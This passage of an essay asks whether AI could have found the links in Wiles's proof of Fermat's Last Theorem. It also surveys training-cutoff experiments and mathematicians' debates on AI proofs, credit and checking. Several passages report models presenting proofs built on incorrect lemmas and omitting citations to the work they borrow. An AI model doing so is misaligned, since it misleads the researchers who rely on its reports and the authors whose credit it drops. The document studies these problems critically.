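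Computing offered another way to find the link. Hasse's bound allows 5 values for a₂, 7 for a₃, 9 for a₅, 11 for a₇ and 15 for a₁₃. If all of these were equally likely, an unrelated form would agree with a given curve at all five primes about once in 52,000 tries. For the first ten primes other than 11, it would agree about once in 140 billion, so comparing a thousand curves with a thousand forms should produce no accidental matches. The knot experiment and the discovery of murmurations picked out much vaguer patterns, but in both cases people had already assembled the data. Few people in 1955 had any reason to put elliptic curves and modular forms in the same table.

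With such a table, part of Weil's rule would have been easy to spot. The earlier examples of conductor 11, 19 and 33 match forms whose level is the product of the primes where the curve becomes singular. The level is less obvious for the curve y² = x³ + 4x, which becomes singular only modulo 2 but matches a form of level 32. A computer could find the 32 by trying one level after another, but explaining why it is 2⁵ and not another power of 2 requires the theory of the conductor. Weil also had to extend Hecke's theorem, but that was a fairly well-defined problem of the kind models now often solve.

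### Whether Frey's curve was out of reach

Gangloff uses Frey's curve as an example of a step that no search could have taken. He accepts that current systems can work backwards from a goal through known lemmas, but he thinks Frey did something different by building a new object to connect the goal with another subject. He argues that none of the elliptic curves people had studied would have suggested this one, and that "there was no space of candidates to search until Frey built one".

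The history is evidence against this claim. Hellegouarch and Demyanenko independently connected Fermat's equation with such curves about fifteen years before Frey's manuscript. This suggests that the construction was not especially hard to find for someone who studied points of finite order.

Simple algebra shows why. If a cubic has three rational roots, the distance between the outer two is the sum of the other two distances, so the distances satisfy A + B = C. Conversely, any such sum gives the curve y² = x(x − A)(x + B). Fermat's equation is a sum of this kind in which A, B and C are p-th powers. In Gangloff's terms, this is a plug. A system told to make an elliptic curve from a sum of two numbers would have few simpler candidates to try.

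Gangloff could reply that the curve's relevance to modularity was still new, and he does say it had no precedent. According to McLarty, the earlier work had not seemed promising because it relied on points of finite order, and Serre told a seminar in the early 1970s that very little was known about them. McLarty traces the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to two beginnings in the late 1960s: the work of Hellegouarch and Demyanenko, and the Langlands program. At first their only connection was that both came from Weil's lifelong project of bringing geometry into number theory.

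Even so, asking whether Hellegouarch's curve is modular only combines a known object with a known conjecture, and a machine can search through such combinations. Suppose a library in 1984 contained 1,000 results about Fermat's equation and 100 conjectures that might be relevant to them. That makes 100,000 pairs, so on Gowers's measure a hint identifying the right pair would be about 17 bits long. Listing the pairs would be easy, but recognising the right one would be much harder. Nobody could test the idea by counting points, because the curve exists only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Even Frey had only an incomplete argument.

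The system would also have had to find Hellegouarch's work and see that it mattered. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that gives each theorem a short description in ordinary language. It could plausibly find a theorem relating Fermat's equation to elliptic curves for someone who asked for one, but that person would already have thought of elliptic curves. Someone who asked only about Fermat's equation would probably see mostly work on factorisation, which McLarty says was the main way of proving new cases until the 1980s. *TheoremGraph* (2026) tests whether models can identify the theorem cited in each of 149 passages from recent mathematics papers when the citation is removed. This is easier than Frey's step because the author of each passage has already found a use for the theorem.

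The unit distance disproof is the best evidence that a model could have taken Frey's step, since nobody had suggested number fields to the model. But that model's idea led to a complete proof in the same attempt, which showed that the idea was right. A model that thought of Frey's idea in 1984 would have had to recognise that it was worth pursuing even though the argument was unfinished and depended on an unproved conjecture. That makes Frey's step harder than an ordinary transfer of a tool between fields, but some kind of search might still have found it.

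### Ribet's theorem and R = T

Ribet's theorem is probably the step that today's systems could manage most easily. Serre had stated precisely what to prove, and there were good reasons to believe it. The proof was difficult, but models proved several difficult statements of this kind in 2026.

R = T is much harder to attribute to wide reading. Wiles took years to discover that he should compare these two rings, and then he had to invent a way to do it. The closest comparison from 2026 is the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, but in that case what the construction had to achieve was already known from an analogy.

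Some people see the beginnings of this ability in the unit distance disproof. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance. His reason is that the model introduced small new abstractions as it worked, although it still combined ideas from the literature. R and T are larger abstractions, and no result from 2026 shows a model inventing anything comparable by itself.

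### Why asking a current model would not settle it

Asking a current model to look for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as if it were 1984 wouldn't show whether an AI could have found the links, because the model's training data includes accounts of Wiles's proof. Panchekha makes the same point about calculus, evolution and special relativity.

Telling the model to forget is unlikely to help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction, which tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it never learned anything later. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, write that such instructions fail when the forbidden knowledge is causally related to the answer. They instead train a model to stop making claims that rely on later knowledge, and reward it for doing the task well only once it has stopped making them. This might stop a model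 from mentioning Wiles, but the model could still try elliptic curves first because it knows that they work.

In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes deleting a theorem from a model, together with its paraphrases, the lemmas that imply it and any longer chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model would then try to prove the theorem, and Lean would check the proof. Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges that models can often reconstruct deleted facts from related ones.

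For Fermat's Last Theorem, an enormous amount of text would have to be deleted from the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text written after a given date can reveal an outcome without ever mentioning the question. For example, a number theory textbook from 2005 might not mention Fermat but devote several chapters to modularity because of Wiles's work on it. Training on that book would give a model a strong hint to try modularity.

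### Training only on old text

A better test is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying success "would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

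For the Fermat links, different training cutoffs would test different steps. A model trained on text up to 1954 could draw on Hecke's work but not Taniyama's. With a 1981 cutoff, it could draw on both Hellegouarch's work and the modularity conjecture, but not Frey's proposal. With a 1986 cutoff, it would have to prove modularity without Mazur's deformation theory.

The experiments so far have been much less ambitious. According to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. One output described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of the output imitated the language of old physics texts without apparent understanding of the physics.

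Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, the part that Zahavy thinks a model could not come up with. The model still failed, so it was probably too weak even for the deductions that Zahavy considers feasible. Its failure is therefore little evidence of whether a stronger model could come up with the thought experiment itself.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper. In the simpler test they report, they showed models trained on this old text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple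 line or a small change to an example. In one case, they gave talkie a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that moves them back by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Another way to remove later knowledge is to use artificial data. 张 reports that Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would find the law of gravitation, but it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. This failure is relevant because modularity is also valuable as a single rule that covers every case. However, the model was specialised for orbits, so this is weak evidence about language models that can reason in writing and test their own ideas.

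### Whether a model can discover zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake ran a controlled experiment in elementary mathematics in *Nothing from Something* (2026). They took a large collection of web text, turned most numbers into words and removed any document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left about 45 percent of the documents. They trained a small language model on these and then on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10.

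The model never learned to solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. Neither did versions that had read unfiltered text or no text at all. But when the training included 64 problems with zero, the model solved more than 60 percent of new ones. Models that had read ordinary text needed about half as many of these examples as models that had not.

This result weakens the argument from breadth less than it seems to. No answer in the original training problems began with 0, so a model that learned them well also learned not to begin an answer that way. The model also did badly when the team left out 9 instead of 0, and better when they left out digits in the middle of the range, which suggests a general difficulty with extrapolation. It also had to answer without working anything out in writing. Still, the experiment shows that a small model won't necessarily extend a system of numbers when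 a problem requires it.

### Tests with more recent dates

Researchers can test much stronger models by choosing a very recent date. In Huang's test of this kind, a model that predated the disproof of the sum-product conjecture usually found a disproof of its own. This is the clearest success among these experiments, and it shows that a model can find a distant tool without having read the answer.

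Results on other research problems are less encouraging. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on scientific problems taken from 30 papers and finds that they do worse on papers published after their training data ends. This suggests that memory helps them on older papers, though newer problems may also differ in other ways. Such tests can only use links that people have found very recently, so they cannot directly show whether a model would have found those behind Wiles's proof.

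### How later knowledge gets in

Keeping later knowledge out of a collection of old text is difficult. Levine and colleagues note that catalogues give wrong dates and that modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. They used a program to filter out documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The larger version can produce information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

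Preparing the text and the model can introduce further leaks. Ordinary scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output gets only 30 percent of the performance it would get from human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but tends to insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers while training talkie to hold conversations. In an experiment on Fermat's Last Theorem, a judge whose training data covered Wiles's proof might reward any mention of modular forms.

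Researchers check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data by testing the model on dated events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measures how probable each description is under the model and whether the model can recall the event. If it recalls events from after 1913, later text has probably leaked in. The probabilities are harder to interpret. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, finds that models trained on older text assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events whether or not their training text stops at 1840.

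An experiment in mathematics would need more specific checks. A single modern footnote about Frey's curve could spoil it without giving the model any information about later wars or presidents. Researchers would have to search the training text for later theorems and terms, and test the model on them.

Even without leaks, there may be too little usable text. Levine and colleagues estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far too weak for research in number theory. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to then, but Hecke's theorem and nearly everything else that led to Wiles's proof came later. Further training on problems whose solutions a computer can check might make the model much stronger. Researchers would also have to restrict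 the checker's library, Mathlib, because its definitions reflect what mathematicians later found useful.

### What would count for each side

Suppose someone built a model that could prove theorems as well as the best models of 2026 but knew nothing from after 1981. The fairest test would be to ask it to prove or disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, in a prompt that doesn't mention elliptic curves. The test would also include problems that are still open, so that the model couldn't infer from being given a problem that a solution exists.

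If the model repeatedly proposed that the curve from a Fermat solution could not be modular, and gave reasons like Frey's, then Gangloff would be wrong about one of his main examples. The model would have to single out this idea as promising, because if it only listed the idea among 100,000 possible connections, people would still have to find it there.

A failure would support Gangloff only if the same model could solve other problems from the 1980s whose solutions used tools already in print. Otherwise the model might just be too weak. If it succeeded only after a hint to consider elliptic curves, that would fit Gowers's view better, since the model could take the step but had trouble choosing it among many others.

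Asking a model whose training data stopped at 1986 to prove modularity would be a stronger test of the argument from new theory. If the model invented something equivalent to R and T, it would have produced the kind of concept Gangloff thinks is out of reach. It might instead find a different proof using only tools mathematicians already had. That would support the argument from breadth in another way, by showing that the new theory Wiles used was not necessary.

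## Whether links found by AI help human mathematicians

Most of what number theorists gained from Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from understanding it. If a machine had proved the theorem in 1986 in millions of lines that nobody could follow, they would have been certain of something they mostly believed already, and as Mazur observed, the theorem had no direct applications. They would not have had the method of proving R = T, which they have since used to prove modularity well beyond the curves that Fermat's Last Theorem required.

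### The case that an unexplained link is worth little

In September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists made a similar argument in a signed declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a good landmark because anyone who solved it had almost certainly found new methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those methods until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions often appear in a rush, without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. They say the ideas in these solutions will never become "fully alive" unless people are willing to develop them afterwards.

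In his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao explained how solving problems could stop advancing the other goals of mathematics, which include building theories, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of all of them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. For example, a company that aims only to solve problems can solve more of them without training any students.

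Tao expected a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs appear faster than people can check, explain, referee and absorb them. The database of Erdős problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many had no expert vouching for them, and some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to judge them. By October, Tao wrote in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) that the era of abundance was beginning.

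Good writing may not solve this. Readers can tell from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark where the author struggled, and so where they should slow down. Tao worries that AI could remove these signs when it polishes a text, leaving it easy to read but hard to learn from. He says that Jean Bourgain's papers greatly frustrated him when he was young, but that struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought. Losing these signs would matter especially in a proof that links two fields, because most of its readers are beginners in one of them.

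In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. He argues that producing theorems and proofs faster only widens the gap between what has been proved and what people understand. He gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Early in his career, William Thurston proved so many results about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that mathematicians began advising one another to avoid the subject. Within a couple of years they had left the field, although Thurston thought there was plenty left to discover.

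Collas also cites a comparison of language models' ideas with human papers, in which the models' ideas were "disproportionately concentrated around bridge-like opportunities". If the same is true in mathematics, models will propose many links between fields, and few people will know both fields well enough to judge them.

### Using a link without understanding its proof

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but it also drew objections. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested. He says it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, but that this is also true of some human proofs.

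The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports him on this point. Ribet showed that modularity would imply the theorem years before anyone could prove modularity. He needed to know exactly what the conjecture stated, not why it was true. Others can use a correspondence in the same way once someone has stated it clearly and proved it.

The medallists' argument is stronger for tool transfers, where the most useful thing to learn is often how to make the tool work. Few mathematicians needed to know that the unit distance conjecture is false. The method was more valuable, and four people soon adapted it to the sum-product conjecture, two of whom had already helped to rewrite the model's proof.

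Knowing that a statement is true can help mathematicians even when its proof is hard to understand. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is very hard to read, but it made some results that had depended on the hypothesis unconditional. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, agrees that such knowledge has value even when the proof explains nothing. But he would not consider the work finished if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true.

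Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects to ranking understanding above solving problems. Some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, and others solve problems mainly to understand. He thinks it is good to have both.

He nevertheless agrees that people learn from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of consecutive n-th powers always leads to a constant sequence with the value n! (n factorial). This helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later, though it did not prove the theorem. He might never have looked for the pattern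 if a machine had given him the answer at the start.

András Juhász of Oxford thinks mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working (Proofs and Prompts, *AI and Mathematics*, 2026).

### How one mathematician digested a model's idea

*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes in detail how people learned from a model's result. The problem was about how many different sums can result from adding every pair of numbers in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums, the fewest possible for four numbers, and {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10, the most possible. Mel Nathanson had shown that every count between the minimum and the maximum occurs for some set of k numbers below 2ᵏ, and asked whether this could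 be done with smaller numbers.

After 17 minutes, the model produced a construction whose largest number grows only like k², which is the best possible rate. It replaced the powers of 2 in Nathanson's argument with a more compact set whose sums are still all different. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} also gives 10 sums. Such sets were well known, but Gowers suspects that Nathanson hadn't used one because he had written his proof as an induction, which made it hard to see where one would fit.

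The harder question concerns sums of h numbers at a time. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which counts occur when k is large, but the numbers in his sets grew exponentially with k. He built the sets partly from geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64. Because each number is four times the one before, different sums are sometimes equal. If 0 is also in the set, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 equals 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. Rajagopal used these coincidences to control the number of distinct sums.

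The model's construction starts with a compact set that has almost no coincidences, then includes four times each member as well. The resulting set has about half as many of the coincidences Rajagopal needed as a geometric series of the same size, which is enough. Its largest number grows only like a fixed power of k. Rajagopal called the idea "original and clever" and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The rest of the proof closely follows his.

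Gowers says he contributed no mathematics. On this harder question, the model took about 39 minutes to find and check its arguments and another 79 to write them up. But Gowers could not easily check the result, because he would first have had to read Rajagopal's paper. He sent the result to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal.

Besides approving the proof, Rajagopal explained its main idea for readers outside the subject, replaced one of the model's constructions with a more efficient one, and listed which parts of the proof correspond to which parts of his paper. He also calculated an explicit bound of k to the power 10h³. For sums of three numbers (h = 3), that is k²⁷⁰, while the best possible bound could be as low as about k³. The post does not record how long this work took, but Rajagopal had spent the previous summer on the underlying problem, and someone new to it would have needed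 far longer.

Some AI proofs need less rewriting. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which experts refereed four AI systems' solutions to ten research problems whose answers nobody had posted online. The referees also judged how well the solutions were written, and for seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed only minor revisions. However, the referees were specialists, and a proof that satisfies a specialist in one field may still confuse the people in another field who would gain most from it.

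### What mathematicians report about using models

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote in *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2025) that language models helped him with writing code, searching the literature and formatting, but not with proofs, reading papers or learning new mathematics.

His best example of looking across fields was a literature search. He suspected from some algebraic geometry that every finite connected graph should have a natural space of polynomials whose dimension is the number of its spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a loop. A triangle has three, because leaving out any one of its edges gives a spanning tree. A model suggested a few papers, and they included exactly the result he wanted, which a keyword search would probably have missed. He still had to read the papers himself,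 because models' summaries often had wrong details.

A year later, in an update with the same title (2026), Pixton estimated that models speed up his research by no more than about 15 percent. Searching and coding had never taken up much of his time. If they take an eighth of someone's working time, a model that did them instantly would let that person do only about 14 percent more. Pixton says the main limit is how well he understands the mathematics, which depends on how long he has spent thinking about it.

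By then he had found models good at what he calls sanity checking. He describes a statement he is unsure about and asks whether it has a simple counterexample or a standard proof. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask before taking a break. He still finds models poor at explaining other people's papers.

He also describes a failure. He asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he had suggested, and it produced a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but each of the other three relied on a believable lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. He spent a few days trying to understand and repair the lemmas before replacing them with a better argument of his own. In hindsight, he should have kept the observation and ignored the rest.

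Others are more enthusiastic. In the pseudonymous essay *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a gain of around 50 percent, but says that the need to understand the mathematics is a limit. Both this figure and the earlier percentage are personal impressions, since neither writer compared similar projects done with and without AI. In the abstract for a talk, *How good are LLMs at Maths Research?*, Michel van Garrel writes that models' ability to find connections between distinct mathematical structures "might take your breath away". He doesn't describe any of those connections there, so the abstract is evidence of his enthusiasm more than of what models can do.

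The evidence about how many mathematicians use these tools is firmer. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for disclosures of AI use.

| Disclosed use of AI | Share of papers in March | Share of papers in August (to the 20th) |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 4.75% | 24.14% |
| Contribution to the mathematics, such as part of a proof | 1.39% | 14.09% |
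| Literature and references | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The true figures may be higher, because some authors do not disclose their use of AI. The team also used a language model to classify the papers and had not finished checking the results by hand. The study has no category for links between fields, so it cannot show how often AI helped to find one. Use varied widely by subject. AI contributed to the mathematics in almost 12 percent of combinatorics papers, but in only about 2 percent (4 of 216) of papers in quantum algebra, the subject that includes the vertex operator algebras behind moonshine.

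### How to check a proposed link

These accounts suggest a procedure for checking a link that a model proposes. The quicker tests come first, so that most false claims fail before anyone has spent days on them.

1. Restate the claim without either field's jargon. Pixton finds that writing out a question in full often clears it up before he asks a model anything. A plain statement also lets specialists from both fields judge the same claim.
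2. Confirm that the theorems it cites exist and apply. Idrissi often sees an extra assumption slip into an argument, or a theorem used where its conditions don't hold, surrounded by a great deal of sensible mathematics. Taniyama misapplied Hecke's theorem in just this way, so an error here may be a reason to repair the argument instead of abandoning the link.
3. Compute small cases, including awkward ones. In 2025 Pixton saw a model's proof that treated odd and even n separately and then assumed, for even n, that n/2 was odd. Trying n = 4 is enough to expose the mistake.
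4. Search for earlier uses of the tool and earlier proofs of the result. GPT-5.2's proof for Erdős problem 333 would have passed the first three tests, but Erdős had settled the problem in 1977.
5. Prove the claim in a form that people can follow, or formalise it in Lean. A person should write the formal statement, or at least check it, before the model starts on the proof.

The last precaution matters because Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Collas cites a project whose members discovered partway through that their formal statement was not the theorem they had meant. Such a mismatch can arise because Lean gives functions arbitrary values where they are normally undefined. For example, it defines 1/0 as 0, so the statement that some number has reciprocal 0 is true in Lean but false in ordinary mathematics.

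The first conjecture linking a knot's signature to its slope was false, even though several large data sets supported it. Mathematicians discovered this only when they tested knots they had picked as likely counterexamples. Testing more knots of the original kind would probably not have revealed the error.

Other models can help with these checks. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three of them and asks what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer also asks other models to find flaws in an argument, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words.

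### Who pays for false claims

Within minutes, a model can produce a claim that takes an expert days to refute. Suppose a model proposes ten links, only one of them is real, and a full check takes eight hours per link. Checking them all takes 80 hours. If an hour of quick tests on each link rules out eight of the nine false ones, the total falls to 26 hours. That is still a lot of expert work for one link, and the person who asked the model may not be the one who does it.

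Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the news site inews24 in September 2026 that he sees more and more papers by people without mathematical training who have used an AI model to find a small counterexample. He says that the authors often do not understand the content and that the papers are unpleasant to read. Tao proposes shifting some of the burden back to authors with a rule that they should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work, even if a computer has verified the proof.

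The people who might do much of the checking and explaining are worried about their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Strain on reviewing was among the most widely shared concerns, whatever respondents thought of AI in general. The survey spread through colleagues and group chats, so it may not represent all young mathematicians. But if many of them leave, fewer people will be available to turn a machine's proof into something others can use.

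M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, partly blames mathematicians themselves. In his response to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, he notes that departments have long counted papers when deciding whom to hire, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them.

### Credit for borrowed tools

A tool transfer depends on whoever made the tool, often someone who has never worked on the problem it solves. Mathematicians usually acknowledge this with a citation, but models often leave it out, as Wood complained about the unit distance paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks authors to make an active effort to trace the sources of AI-assisted results, and to say so when they cannot.

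Collas argues that citations both credit earlier work and direct readers to the work that advanced understanding. This is especially useful for a link between fields, because a geometer who first meets class field towers in a paper about points in the plane needs to know where to learn about them.

Gowers thought that Rajagopal deserved plenty of credit for the framework that the model's result on sums extended, but that nobody needed credit for the result itself. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster announced a result with Alpöge about fluids whose motion breaks down in finite time. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks mathematicians can take "communal pride" in a model's good ideas. That is easier when they can see whose work the ideas came from.

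Credit is harder to settle when the model extends work that someone has not yet published. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues described showing work in progress to a visiting student, who then sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The group had chosen to work on that problem with little AI involvement. If such incidents become common, mathematicians may stop discussing unfinished work with people from other groups and lose conversations like the one between Jones and Birman.

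### Whether mathematicians will specialise less

Models make it easier to explore an unfamiliar field. Collas thinks that a doctoral student, or an established researcher working outside their specialty, can now test an idea in afternoons instead of months. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to use AI to explore a rapidly expanding body of mathematics. They also want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records, and to judge people more by talks, discussion and mentoring. That would weaken one reason to specialise, which is that years spent on a narrow subject improve the chance of proving a result first.

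The need to check a model's output makes it less helpful. In 2025 Pixton advised extreme caution when reading what models write on any subject the reader does not already know well. Idrissi says finding the one mistake in an otherwise sensible argument requires real expertise. Even Gowers, a leading combinatorialist, relied on a student who had worked on the exact problem.

Beginners may find it harder to gain that expertise. Gowers notes that supervisors used to start students on fairly easy open problems, many of which a model can now solve. Students can work with models on harder problems instead, but he thinks people who have solved difficult problems themselves will be better at using AI to solve others.

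Models probably make it easier for mathematicians to look outside their specialty. They also make it more valuable to know at least one subject well enough to recognise a false claim. A link between two fields may therefore still need two specialists, as the Jones polynomial did, but a model could give them a reason to meet.
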